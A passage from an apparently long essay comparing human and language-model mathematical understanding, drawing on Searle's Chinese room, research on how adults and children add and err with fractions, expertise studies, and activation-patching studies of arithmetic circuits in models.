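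Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are just squiggles to him. Somebody gives him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the third batch "questions" and the shapes he hands back "answers". He becomes so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he has done everything with the Chinese that a computer running a program would do, Searle concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for understanding.

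Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he holds that a computer's understanding of a story is not just "partial or incomplete" but zero, the same as an adding machine's.

The programs that Searle knew had handwritten rules, whereas a language model has learned weights. His argument still applies, because he could in principle do the model's calculations by hand too, multiplying and adding numbers until he got the next Chinese character. He considered a similar case, in which a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that copies the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's view, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

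The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

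Some defenders of the systems reply argue that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle finds this implausible because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also thinks that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

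Searle's answer infers that nothing in the man understands because the man doesn't. That inference is not valid in general, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when an expensive house has a cheap doorbell. But Searle is right that the defenders have given no independent reason to think that the Chinese subsystem understands. They point to its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

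### What the man learns depends on the book

Levesque asks what is in Searle's book. If it were a manual for translating between Chinese and English, with vocabulary, grammar and examples, anybody who memorised it would have learned some Chinese. Searle's argument needs a book that lets someone produce perfect Chinese without learning any, and Levesque doubts that such a book could exist. Since nobody knows what a book for conversation would look like, he returns to his own room for sums and writes a book for that.

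The book has a few short procedures and a table of the sums of all pairs of single digits, each sum written with two digits. To add 7 to 158, the reader looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, which gives 06. He keeps the 6 and looks up the 0 with the last digit, 1, which gives 01. He keeps the 1, and the digits he has kept make 165. Another procedure repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and another works through the columns from right to left. The book is the size of a pamphlet, and it gives the correct sum for any of the 10²⁰⁰ possible lists.

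Levesque claims that anyone who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add. This sounds right, because children learn to add in much the same way. The pamphlet also relies on looking things up, but only for single digits. Levesque would even accept a procedure that looked up the sums of ten-digit numbers and combined them to add a longer list, which he describes as addition in base 10¹⁰. But someone who merely memorised the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would not know how to add, because those answers provide no method for longer problems. So for Levesque, knowing how to add depends on whether the method extends to new cases, not on how much of it comes from memory.

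Levesque concludes that a real person can't produce such sums without adding, and that it should be even harder to fake Chinese. The part about Chinese is only an analogy, though, and Levesque admits that someone who has memorised the pamphlet may never have heard of addition and may not realise that the signs stand for numbers. Searle could reply that this person can add in the same way that the man in the room can answer questions, without understanding what he is doing.

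### Does the argument count against a pupil?

In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport describes using a spreadsheet to add two numbers without understanding that he was adding. His teaching assistant had told him to enter certain data into the cells, and he understood only when she told him that this was how to add. The sum was right either way, and Rapaport concludes that following an algorithm "blindly" is enough to accomplish the task.

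A pupil who has memorised long multiplication usually understands more than the man in the Chinese room, who doesn't even know that anyone has asked him a question. She can count out 98 marbles, she knows that 102 is more than 98, and she knows that 98 × 102 is the number of marbles in 98 rows of 102. She may not know why the procedure works, in which case Skemp would call her understanding instrumental. Searle's argument is about what symbols mean, not why rules work, so it counts less against her.

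Relying on a memorised rule does count against some pupils' understanding. A student who has learned that x³ "becomes" 3x² and x⁴ "becomes" 4x³, but has no idea what a derivative is, understands derivatives about as little as the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Teachers would recognise this kind of student and could say what she was missing without a theory of the brain.

If the argument is right that following the steps is not sufficient for understanding, then a pupil who understands multiplication must do so because of something else she knows or can do. The same should apply to a model. Following a memorised procedure is no more evidence that the model lacks understanding than that the pupil does, and what matters is whether the model has anything else. Searle thinks it can't, because everything else in a computer is just more symbol manipulation, while the pupil's brain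 has the power to give symbols meaning. So he judges the pupil and the computer differently because of his view of brains and programs, not because of anything about memorised procedures.

### Do numerals need a link to the physical world?

If the man in the room fails to understand because he doesn't know what the symbols stand for, perhaps he needs contact with the things themselves, such as hamburgers. Millière and Buckner trace this worry about language models to the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a model trained only on text has the same problem and so can't learn meaning. Searle did not think contact with the world would help a computer, because even if the room were inside a robot with a camera, the man would receive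 the pictures as more symbols.

One reply relies on the history of words. A person can refer to Euclid while knowing almost nothing about him, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. A model trained on human writing might inherit such links. But speakers may also have to intend to use a name as others do, and it isn't clear that models have intentions.

Another reply is that a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains plenty of evidence about these connections. Millière and Buckner object that a model may pick up correlations between words without the inferences that would give a concept its role.

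This second reply is more convincing for numbers than for words like "hamburger". Much of what there is to know about 0 lies in its relations to other numbers, such as the fact that adding it changes nothing. If somebody used Levesque's pamphlet with unfamiliar signs in place of the digits, she might notice that one sign, combined with any other, always gives the other back. She might then guess that it means zero and work out that the table is for addition. By contrast, Searle could study the Chinese symbols in his room for years without discovering that any of them meant "hamburger".

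Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate whether even a calculator can mean numbers by its numerals. Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that his calculator, "Cal", calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people would deny this conclusion, so he asks which premise they reject, and insists that a standard that rules out Cal must not also rule out people. The philosopher Fred Dretske had proposed that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it because they lack the right causal connection with things, such as the one between the word "dog" and the sight of dogs. Hauser replies that nobody can see a number, so at most we could require someone who uses numerals to be able to count something. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum, and Cal can count key presses.

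Rapaport answers that pocket calculators think only in a weak and unexciting sense, which seems fair. If counting key presses is enough of a link to the world, then such a link is too easy to establish to tell us much about understanding. The ability account gives a better reason for crediting Cal with little understanding, because it points to how little Cal can do with numbers. For instance, Cal can't determine whether a shopping bill calls for adding or multiplying.

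Applied mathematics does require some knowledge of the world. Skemp's pupils knew what 20 and 15 meant, but to find the area of a field they also had to think about squares on the ground. But such knowledge need not come through one's own senses. Hauser gives the example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but whose books contain many words for things she could neither see nor hear. It would be absurd to say those words meant nothing to her.

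### Copying Euclid's algorithm

In *Euclid Writes an Algorithm*, Leslie Lamport (2011) tells a fairy tale in which a traveller teaches Euclid a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The traveller learned it from Eudoxus, who never revealed the proof, and Euclid wonders whether it is correct. Programmers who copy the method from a website also lack a proof, but many of them don't wonder whether it is correct.

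The method is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller number by the remainder, and carry on until the remainder is 0. For 1071 and 462 this gives

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last divisor is 21, so the greatest common divisor is 21. The code takes about four lines. A programmer can paste it in, and a language model can write it from training because it appears in many textbooks and programs. Either way, it gives the right answer for any two positive whole numbers. By Block's standard, the answer 21 reflects the intelligence of whoever discovered the method. But using the method well requires several things that are not in the code.

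First, she has to recognise that the method applies. Suppose a floor measures 10.71 metres by 4.62 metres, and the owner wants the largest identical square tiles that will cover it without cutting. The question doesn't mention divisors, so she has to see that the side of a tile must go exactly into both lengths, and that in centimetres the lengths are 1071 and 462. The tiles are then 21 centimetres wide, and the floor takes 51 × 22 = 1122 of them. Rosenberg (1992), in *Problem Set 1*, gave programming students another use for the algorithm, putting the sum of two fractions in lowest terms. The exercise specified the method, so the students did not have to recognise that it applied.

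The method also has conditions. Microsoft Excel's built-in function for greatest common divisors ignores anything after the decimal point, so someone who enters the floor's measurements in metres, 10.71 and 4.62, gets the greatest common divisor of 10 and 4, which is 2. A user who remembers what the number is for will notice that two-metre tiles can't fill a width of 4.62 metres. A user can also catch a wrong answer without thinking about floors. If a faulty copy of the code gave 42 for 1071 and 462, that would be wrong because an even number can't divide 1071, which is odd. An answer of 7 would be harder to catch because 7 divides both numbers. But dividing by 7 leaves 153 and 66, which are both divisible by 3, so 7 isn't the greatest common divisor.

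Rosenberg also asked the students to prove the main step in showing that Euclid's method is correct, which is that a and b have the same greatest common divisor as a − b and b. If a number divides both a and b, it also divides a − b. Conversely, if it divides both a − b and b, it divides their sum, a. So subtracting one number from the other never changes which divisors they share. Taking a remainder is repeated subtraction, as in 1071 − 462 − 462 = 147, so the pairs (1071, 462), (462, 147), (147, 21) and (21, 0) all have the same common divisors. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of the last pair, and therefore of the first, is 21. The method has to end because each remainder is a whole number smaller than the one before, and remainders can't go below 0.

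Someone who knows this can see what would break the method. With lengths of 1 and √2, the remainders keep shrinking but are not whole numbers, and the steps go on for ever. She can also adapt it. The Gaussian integers a + bi have no obvious order, so "smaller remainder" makes no sense for them at first. But their norms, a² + b², are whole numbers, and it is enough for the norm of the remainder to shrink. To find a greatest common divisor of 4 + 7i and 5, divide them to get 0.8 + 1.4i and round this to 1 + i. Then

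4 + 7i = (1 + i) × 5 + (−1 + 2i)

The norm has fallen from 25 to 5. Since −1 + 2i divides 5, it is a greatest common divisor. The original four lines of code would not find it, and a programmer who had only copied them would not know what to change.

Someone who copies code may still be able to do some of this. A programmer often looks for an algorithm because she has already recognised for herself what kind of problem she has. Likewise, a model that uses Euclid's algorithm when a user asks about tiles has done more than one that was told to write it. But tiling a floor is a standard exercise, and the proof is in the same textbooks as the code. A model may have learned all of them from its training text, and a student may have memorised them for an exam, so a good explanation of why the method ends is not conclusive evidence that either understands it.

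### Notebooks, notation and tools

Many programmers don't even copy the code, because their programming language already includes the function. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether such aids belong to the user's own mind. In their example, Inga wants to go to a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. In their view, it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside his head, because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts what it contains.

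By these conditions, a formula an engineer keeps on a card and uses every day might count as part of what she knows, while code she found online this morning would not. It would be natural to assess a language model together with the tools it regularly uses. But Otto's notebook only stores a fact. If it contained the proof that Euclid's algorithm ends, Otto might count as believing that the algorithm ends, but he wouldn't understand why unless he could follow the proof.

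Lampinen (2026), in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, argues that people and language models use external symbols in much the same way. This agrees with Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's view that people are pattern-matchers who rely on notation for rigour. Written equations split a hard inference into steps that are easy to see. With practice, people can do some of this in their heads, though only approximately and with mistakes. Neural network researchers proposed this idea forty years ago, and Lampinen thinks it also describes models that write out equations or run programs. For both people and models, the symbols are a tool, and intelligence lies in seeing which path to try.

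Part of Lampinen's evidence comes from teaching people about cyclic groups, in which repeating one operation leads back to the start, as on a clock face. After working through examples, the participants did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. This is fairly weak evidence, since beginners may just need more time. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad are stronger evidence. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard by searching for proofs in the formal language Lean, after people had translated the problems for it. A year later, a system that worked entirely in ordinary language reached gold. The later system did better without Lean, so that strict symbolic tool can't have been the main source of its ability.

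Still, using a tool does not give the user the understanding that went into it. The people who wrote Excel's function presumably knew why Euclid's algorithm works, but a customer who gets a two-metre tile from it does not learn why. Searle made a similar point about the tools themselves. We say that adding machines "know how" to add because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, but he thought that this was only a manner of speaking.

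A defender of the ability account can accept this objection without treating tools as cheating. Excel and its user together can find greatest common divisors that would take her hours on paper. They can't explain why the decimals caused trouble unless she knows why or another part of the system can supply the explanation. So a tool adds to some abilities and leaves others unchanged, for a model as much as for a person. Likewise, a professional mathematician who relies on a theorem without having studied its proof may understand her own argument very well but understand the theorem only as a rule that works.

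## How much of human mathematics is memory and habit?

Levesque's pamphlet for adding columns of numbers includes a table of single-digit sums, and most adults would say they have memorised the same table. They answer 3 + 2 in less than a second, with no sense of having worked anything out. For decades, most psychologists thought they were recalling the answer. Since 2012, a group of researchers in Switzerland and France has argued that adults count to the answer, too fast to notice.

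### Does anybody work out 3 + 2?

Both sides agree that a five-year-old first works out 3 + 2 by counting, often on her fingers. On the recall account, each success strengthens a link in memory between the problem and the answer, until seeing the problem brings the answer to mind. On the counting account, she never stops counting for sums this small, but gets much faster at it.

Participants in *Give or Take* said they recalled the answer to 63% of additions, counted for 24% and turned the problem into an easier one for 10%. But very fast counting would feel just like recall, so researchers time people instead of relying on their reports.

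In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) analysed the response times of 92 adults who answered each sum from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. When the two numbers were different, each extra unit in the answer added about 20 milliseconds, so 4 + 3 took slightly longer than 2 + 1. Barrouillet and Thevenot interpreted this as a sign of counting because they assumed that people recall small and large answers at about the same speed. If these adults were counting, they did so about six times as fast as ordinary silent counting, which takes about 125 milliseconds per step.

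Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, proposed how people might add small numbers by counting automatically. For 3 + 2, the mind represents the 3 as three tokens, something like dots, and matches them one by one to 1, 2 and 3 in the memorised number sequence. It then represents the 2 as two more tokens and matches them to 4 and 5. No tokens are left, so the answer is 5. All the tokens for a number must fit into attention at once, and people can attend to only about four things at a time, so the method should work only for numbers up to 4.

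Researchers timed 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and concentrated on the 51 who reported recalling almost all of the small ones. When the two numbers were different and neither was above 4, each extra unit in the answer added 46 milliseconds to the response time. For problems like 5 + 3, with an answer from 7 to 10 and at least one number above 4, a larger answer took no longer. If people recall all of these answers, it is hard to see why larger answers would take longer only in the smallest problems.

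Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults’ simple addition*, looked at the same times and saw no break at 4. For sums without a 1, the times rise steadily up to answers of 8, as in 6 + 2 and 5 + 3, and drop only for answers of 9 and 10. Chen and Campbell think the pairs that make 10 are unusually familiar because people use them to work out other sums. They also point out that 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 should take the same number of counting steps, yet people added 4 and 1 about 48 milliseconds faster.

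Recall could also be slower for larger answers. In Campbell's 1995 model, seeing 4 + 3 also activates similar problems, such as 5 + 3, which compete with the right one. The competition is stronger among larger numbers because people find 7 and 8 harder to tell apart than 2 and 3. A computer version of the model predicted the times for the twelve disputed sums with a correlation of 0.96, but it did not reproduce the extra speed of sums with a 1 either.

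Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, reply that the break disappears only if one leaves out the answers 9 and 10. Their participants solved sums to 10 no faster than sums to 9, so they see no reason to treat 10 as special. They add that Campbell's model predicts slower answers for larger sums in the middle range as well, but they found no such effect there.

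Their reply leaves out the evidence from practice, which is the hardest for the counting account to explain. Practising a procedure should speed it up wherever it applies. People who practise 0 + 3 do get faster at 0 + 8, presumably because both use the rule that adding 0 changes nothing. Practice also carries over in alphabet sums such as B + 5 = G, where people do count. But in a series of experiments that Campbell began with Leah Beech, practising sums like 4 + 3 did not make people faster at sums like 3 + 2, as one would expect if people store each answer separately.

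Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect of seeing a plus sign early shows that people add by counting. In 2012 Michel Fayol and Thevenot showed Swiss engineering students the sign of a problem 150 milliseconds before the numbers. The students solved additions and subtractions 40 to 60 milliseconds faster, but not multiplications. Fayol and Thevenot argued that a plus sign lets people start counting early, whereas people recall products and have no procedure to start. Three years later Chen and Campbell tested 144 Chinese and Canadian adults and found that an early sign also helped with multiplication and with doubles such as 3 + 3. Both sides think people recall doubles, so the benefit of an early sign does not show that people are counting.

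Brain scans have given the counting side some support. *What's Behind a "+" Sign?* found that seeing a plus sign on its own activated regions that direct attention in space, and that people with a stronger response gained more from seeing the sign early. This fits the idea that people add by moving along a mental number line, although attention might shift without contributing to the addition. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, scanned 128 people aged 8 and over. They looked for regions that were more active for larger sums in 8- and 9-year-olds, many of whom still count. If older people had switched to recall, these regions should have stopped responding to the size of the sum. Instead, one region, in the intraparietal sulcus, responded more strongly to size with age, but only for sums of numbers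 up to 4.

Researchers still disagree about whether people solve simple additions by recall or by counting. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, timed 61 first- and sixth-graders and favoured recall. Larger sums of two different numbers took longer in both age groups, and they did not find the split between very small and slightly larger problems that the counting account requires. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a simulated learner that uses either counting or recall, whichever it estimates will be quicker, and that counts faster with practice. The model reproduced the results of adults who spent three weeks learning alphabet sums and who memorised the larger problems first, presumably because those took longest to count. Neither counting nor recall had taken over by the end.

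An adult who answers 3 + 2 either recalls the answer or runs through a practised counting procedure. Neither is reasoning in any demanding sense, and she can't tell by introspection which one she used. If the counting account is right, people who sincerely say they just remembered the answer are mistaken about how they do the simplest arithmetic.

### Several methods in one person

People clearly use more than one method for larger sums. Someone who recalls 7 + 3 may work out 6 + 9 as 6 + 10 − 1. According to Chen and Campbell, Canadian adults typically report using some procedure for a quarter to a half of additions of single-digit numbers that total more than 10.

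The psychologist Robert Siegler has spent much of his career showing that children mix methods too. Siegler, Im and colleagues review this work in *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*. Preschoolers mostly recall an answer when they can do so reliably and count when they can't. In one study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds who added by counting everything from 1, even for 2 + 9. With practice, almost all of them discovered that they could start from the larger number, though some needed more than 200 problems. One child explained that this way "You don't have to count a very long way."

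None of these children tried a method that makes no sense, such as counting the first number twice. Siegler and colleagues explain this by a "goal sketch", a rough idea of what any acceptable method has to do. An acceptable method for addition has to count each number exactly once. A computer simulation with this requirement built in discovered useful new methods, as children do, and rejected many bad ones without trying them. So even a child who adds by habit can have a standard for judging her habits. The same children seem to have no such standard when they get to fractions a few years later.

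### Learning the wrong lesson from a textbook

To multiply 3/5 by 4/5, one multiplies the numerators together and the denominators together and gets 12/25. Many pupils answer 12/5. They multiply the numerators but keep the denominator 5, as they would in the addition 3/5 + 4/5 = 7/5.

In 2013 Siegler and Aryn Pyke tested sixth- and eighth-graders on fractions. The pupils got 58% of multiplication problems right when the denominators were different but only 37% when the denominators were equal, although the procedure is the same. Most pupils switched methods between nearly identical problems, such as 3/5 × 1/5 and 3/5 × 4/5. They were not much more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

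Siegler and colleagues blame the mix of problems in textbooks. In three popular American series, half of the additions and subtractions of two fractions had equal denominators, but only 4% of the multiplications and divisions did. In a book with a hundred problems of each kind, 54 would have equal denominators, and keeping the denominator would be right for 50 of them. The imbalance has no mathematical justification, but a pupil who goes by what usually works will learn to keep the denominator whenever both fractions have the same one.

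To test whether this could produce children's mistakes, Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler built FARRA ("Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations"), a computer model made of correct and flawed if-then rules. Almost all the flawed rules are correct ones that no longer specify which operation they apply to. For example, "if the problem is an addition and the denominators are equal, add the numerators and keep the denominator" becomes "if the denominators are equal, carry out the operation on the numerators and keep the denominator". Both rules give 7/5 for 3/5 + 4/5, but the flawed one also applies to 3/5 × 4/5, where it gives 12/5 instead of 12/25.

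When several rules fit a problem, FARRA picks one at random, favouring stronger ones. A rule gains strength when FARRA uses it, and gains more if the answer was right. The flawed rule therefore gets stronger with every addition it solves, and the book contains hardly any multiplications with equal denominators, where the rule would give a wrong answer.

The researchers put 1,000 simulated students through the 659 fraction problems in one textbook series, in the book's order, and then gave them Siegler and Pyke's test. The simulated students scored 52%, the same as the children. On multiplication, they got 62% right with unequal denominators and 40% with equal ones. Their mistakes were also similar to the children's, with a correlation of 0.88 between how often each wrong answer came up in the two groups.

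This is a surprisingly good fit for a model that contains no representation of what a fraction is. But the researchers wrote the flawed rules into FARRA, so it can't explain how children come up with them. It does show that a child who has such a rule could learn from her textbook alone to use it in the wrong place. Tripling the amount of practice, balancing the mix of problems and improving the learning settings raised the model's score to 80%, which suggests that the textbook is only part of the cause.

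There is more direct evidence that children pick up these associations, which no teacher would have taught them. Braithwaite and Siegler (2018), in *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, gave sixth- and eighth-graders pairs of numbers with the operation missing, such as 3/5 and 2/5, and asked which operation was likely to go with them. The children chose addition or subtraction more often than multiplication or division when the denominators were equal, and did the opposite for a whole number and a fraction. When they made up their own problems, they also favoured the particular fractions that appear most often in textbooks. Babari, Rütsche and Schalk (2026), in *Learning spurious associations from mathematics textbooks*, repeated and extended the study, and their results again suggest that children learn such associations from their textbooks.

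Changing the mix of problems can change what children understand. Many fourth-graders fill the gap in 8 + 4 = □ + 5 with 12 or 17, because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add. In four middle-school textbooks, only 5% of problems had operations on both sides of the sign. Nicole McNeil and colleagues randomly assigned some second-graders to a workbook with as many problems as a standard one but more variety, including problems with the addition on the right of the equals sign. Five to six months later, these children still understood equality better than classmates who had used the standard workbook.

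Siegler and Pyke's pupils were reliable on familiar kinds of problem and unreliable on others, which is how careful sceptics describe language models. Multiplying fractions with equal denominators is no harder than multiplying other fractions, but the pupils had seen few problems of this kind and did much worse on them.

### Calculating without knowing what to expect

Some pupils who make such mistakes know more about the numbers than their answers suggest.

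In 1985, more than half of a group of American seventh-graders got 6 + .32 wrong, most often by lining up the right-hand digits and answering .38. When Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Siegler asked sixth- and eighth-graders in 2017 whether sums such as 6 + 0.182 are greater than 6, the children said yes 95% of the time. These were different children, but it seems likely that many pupils who write .38 know that adding a positive number to 6 can't give less than 6, and don't use that knowledge while they calculate.

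In *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler asked 92 sixth- and eighth-graders to think aloud while solving decimal problems and afterwards to explain solutions, including why a wrong one was wrong. Many children showed an understanding in their explanations that they had not shown while calculating. Those who voiced more doubt as they worked were also more likely to mention the underlying concepts. Children who explained well calculated more accurately, but mentioning concepts during the calculation was not associated with greater accuracy. Probably the pupils who know the procedure well, like Skemp's relational mathematicians, don't need to think about the reasons, and those who do think about them are often stuck.

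In 2015, Siegler and Lortie-Forgues asked trainee teachers and middle-school pupils to judge, without calculating, whether 31/56 × 17/42 is greater than 31/56. It isn't, because 17/42 of any positive number is less than half of it. On multiplications like this one, with both fractions below 1, the two groups were right only about a third of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. They also scored below chance on division by fractions below 1, but had little trouble with addition, subtraction or fractions above 1. Even people who could multiply fractions correctly on paper and had a good idea of how large each fraction was made these mistakes. Mathematics and science students at a selective university were consistently right.

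Guessing would have produced a score near chance. These people scored below it, probably because they relied on the idea that multiplying makes things bigger and dividing makes them smaller, which years of work with whole numbers had confirmed. They could have multiplied the two fractions, seen that the result was smaller and still not known why. On the ability account, they partly understand multiplication of fractions, since they have one of the relevant abilities but lack another that most teachers would consider basic.

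Results from a national American test show how common the problem is. In 1978, eighth-graders had to choose whether 12/13 + 7/8 is closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Both fractions are almost 1, so the answer is 2, but only 24% of pupils chose it. The most popular answers were 19, the sum of the numerators, and 21, the sum of the denominators. When Lortie-Forgues, Tian and Siegler gave eighth-graders the same question in 2014, 27% got it right.

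### Benny's rules and the captain's age

A pupil can go on like this for years with good marks. In 1973 Stanley Erlwanger published a case study of Benny, a twelve-year-old in an American programme where pupils worked through booklets on their own and took a test after each unit. Benny was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger asked him how he got his answers.

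To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 were both 1.5, which didn't trouble him. He worked out .3 + .4 as .07, because each number had one digit after the point and he thought the answer therefore needed two. This rule is correct for .3 × .4. Like the pupils who keep the denominator in a multiplication, he had applied a rule from one operation to another.

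Benny had worked out his rules from examples, used them consistently and could explain each one. But he thought of mathematics as a huge collection of rules that somebody had made up, and of schoolwork as a hunt for whatever the answer key contained. The programme had given him some reason to think so, because an aide marked the tests against the key and could mark a correct answer wrong if Benny wrote it in a different form, such as 2/4 for 1/2. He concluded that several answers could be right and that the key listed only one of them.

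Benny's case is a problem for anyone who judges understanding by test scores alone. It is less of a problem for the ability account, because a couple of unfamiliar questions were enough to reveal his lack of understanding. His case is also a problem for the view that people, unlike machines, get their mathematics from contact with the world. Benny had presumably shared cakes and spent money like other children, but he didn't connect any of that with the symbols in his booklets.

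In the best-known example of such a disconnection, researchers in Grenoble, France, told 97 primary-school pupils around 1980 that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 calculated an age from the two numbers. The Swiss psychologist Kurt Reusser later used a similar problem about the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. One pupil reasoned that 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 were both too old for a shepherd, but that 125 ÷ 5 = 25 was plausible. The pupil checked whether each answer was realistic but didn't question whether the number of animals had anything to do with the shepherd's age.

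These children may have been manipulating numbers without thinking about what they meant, or they may have understood very well how school problems work. Almost every problem a teacher sets has an answer, and pupils can usually find it by combining the numbers in the text. A pupil who acts on this will nearly always be right, just as she will usually be right to keep the denominator when two fractions share one. The French educator Guy Brousseau called such unspoken expectations between teacher and pupils a didactic contract. Some pupils noticed that something was wrong with problems like the captain's age but answered anyway. When researchers asked what they thought of these problems, they replied that they didn't see what the sheep had to do with the captain.

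Some of the children probably failed to notice the nonsense, and others were probably too obedient to mention it. A teacher can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

### What experts recognise, and what else they do

Much of what experts have over beginners is a larger and better stock of patterns. The classic evidence comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put about sixteen pieces back in the right place and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did hardly any better than the beginner, so his advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than from a better general memory.

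A few years after the chess study, Simon and two other colleagues found that students with experience of algebra could often identify the type of a word problem after hearing only its first few words. "A river steamer" was enough to suggest a problem about boats and currents. Alan Schoenfeld and Douglas Herrmann later asked professors and students to sort mathematics problems into groups. The students tended to put problems about the same objects together, such as circles or polynomials, while the professors grouped problems they would solve in the same way. After an intensive course in problem solving, the students sorted more like the professors. Both groups were matching patterns, but the professors had learned which resemblances matter. Someone who has learned this can see at a glance that 98 × 102 is a difference of squares.

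Superficial patterns also keep some influence over how people do mathematics. People are more likely to answer 20 instead of 14 for 2 + 3 × 4 if the 2 and 3 are printed closer together than the 3 and 4. Siegler and colleagues note that even professional mathematicians fall for misleading associations under some circumstances. They cite a study in which Andreas Obersteiner and colleagues asked mathematicians to compare fractions. When the fractions shared a numerator or a denominator, the mathematicians were a little slower if the larger fraction contained the smaller number, as with 1/3 and 1/5. They still answered correctly, overriding a habit of judging by whole numbers.

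Expertise seems to depend more on being able to override habits than on being free of them. Schoenfeld recorded well over a hundred sessions of students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of them, the students read the problem, quickly settled on an approach and stuck with it until time ran out, whether or not it was working. He also recorded a number theorist working on a geometry problem. The number theorist had not done geometry for years and remembered less of it than the students did. He spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem, tried many ideas, kept checking whether each was leading anywhere and dropped the ones that weren't. He solved the problem, while some students who knew all the geometry they needed failed.

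The same kind of checking would help with fractions. A mathematician multiplies 3/5 by 4/5 as automatically as any pupil, and she might occasionally write 12/5. But she would probably notice that four fifths of something can't be more than the whole of it. If a student asked why the denominators have to be multiplied too, she could draw a square, divide it into twenty-five equal pieces and shade twelve of them. Pupils who have a goal sketch for fractions, in Siegler and colleagues' sense, can already notice that 12/5 is too large.

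Even the best mathematicians can miss errors when they check their own work, and they rely on others to check it too. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, he had been working on it for seven years and believed it was complete. It contained a serious gap, which emerged when one of the referees, Nick Katz, kept asking about a step he couldn't follow and Wiles could not answer him. Wiles needed another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to find a way round the gap.

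## What happens inside a language model when it calculates?

Psychologists who want to know whether an adult counts or recalls when she adds 3 + 2 have to work from response times and brain scans. Researchers who study a language model can read every number inside it, change some of them and run the same sum again. But there are billions of these numbers, and nobody has labelled them.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state to another's, for instance from the "36" in "36 + 59 =" to the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each token, using thousands of small units called neurons. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out a particular computation.

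### Testing a claim about a circuit

A neuron might be active whenever the answer is even and still have no effect on the answer. To find out which parts of a network affect the answer, researchers have to interfere with the network as well as observe it.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a technique called activation patching to find which components of a model matter when it calculates. They chose problems the model could already solve, such as "226 − 68 =", and recorded its activity on an unrelated problem, "21 + 17 =". Then they ran the subtraction again, but replaced a single component's activity with its activity from the addition. If this makes the right answer, 158, less likely and the addition's answer, 38, more likely, the component matters.

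After identifying the important components, the researchers tested them all together. They ablated everything else in the model by replacing its activity with its average over many arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the particular numbers. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, the remaining circuit still accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on the four basic operations. Most of the computation happened in the MLPs, while a few attention heads moved information about the numbers and the operator to the last token.

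A good test also includes a control, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, because damaging enough of almost any network makes it perform worse. Since these researchers looked only at problems the model gets right, their circuits explain its successes better than its mistakes.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

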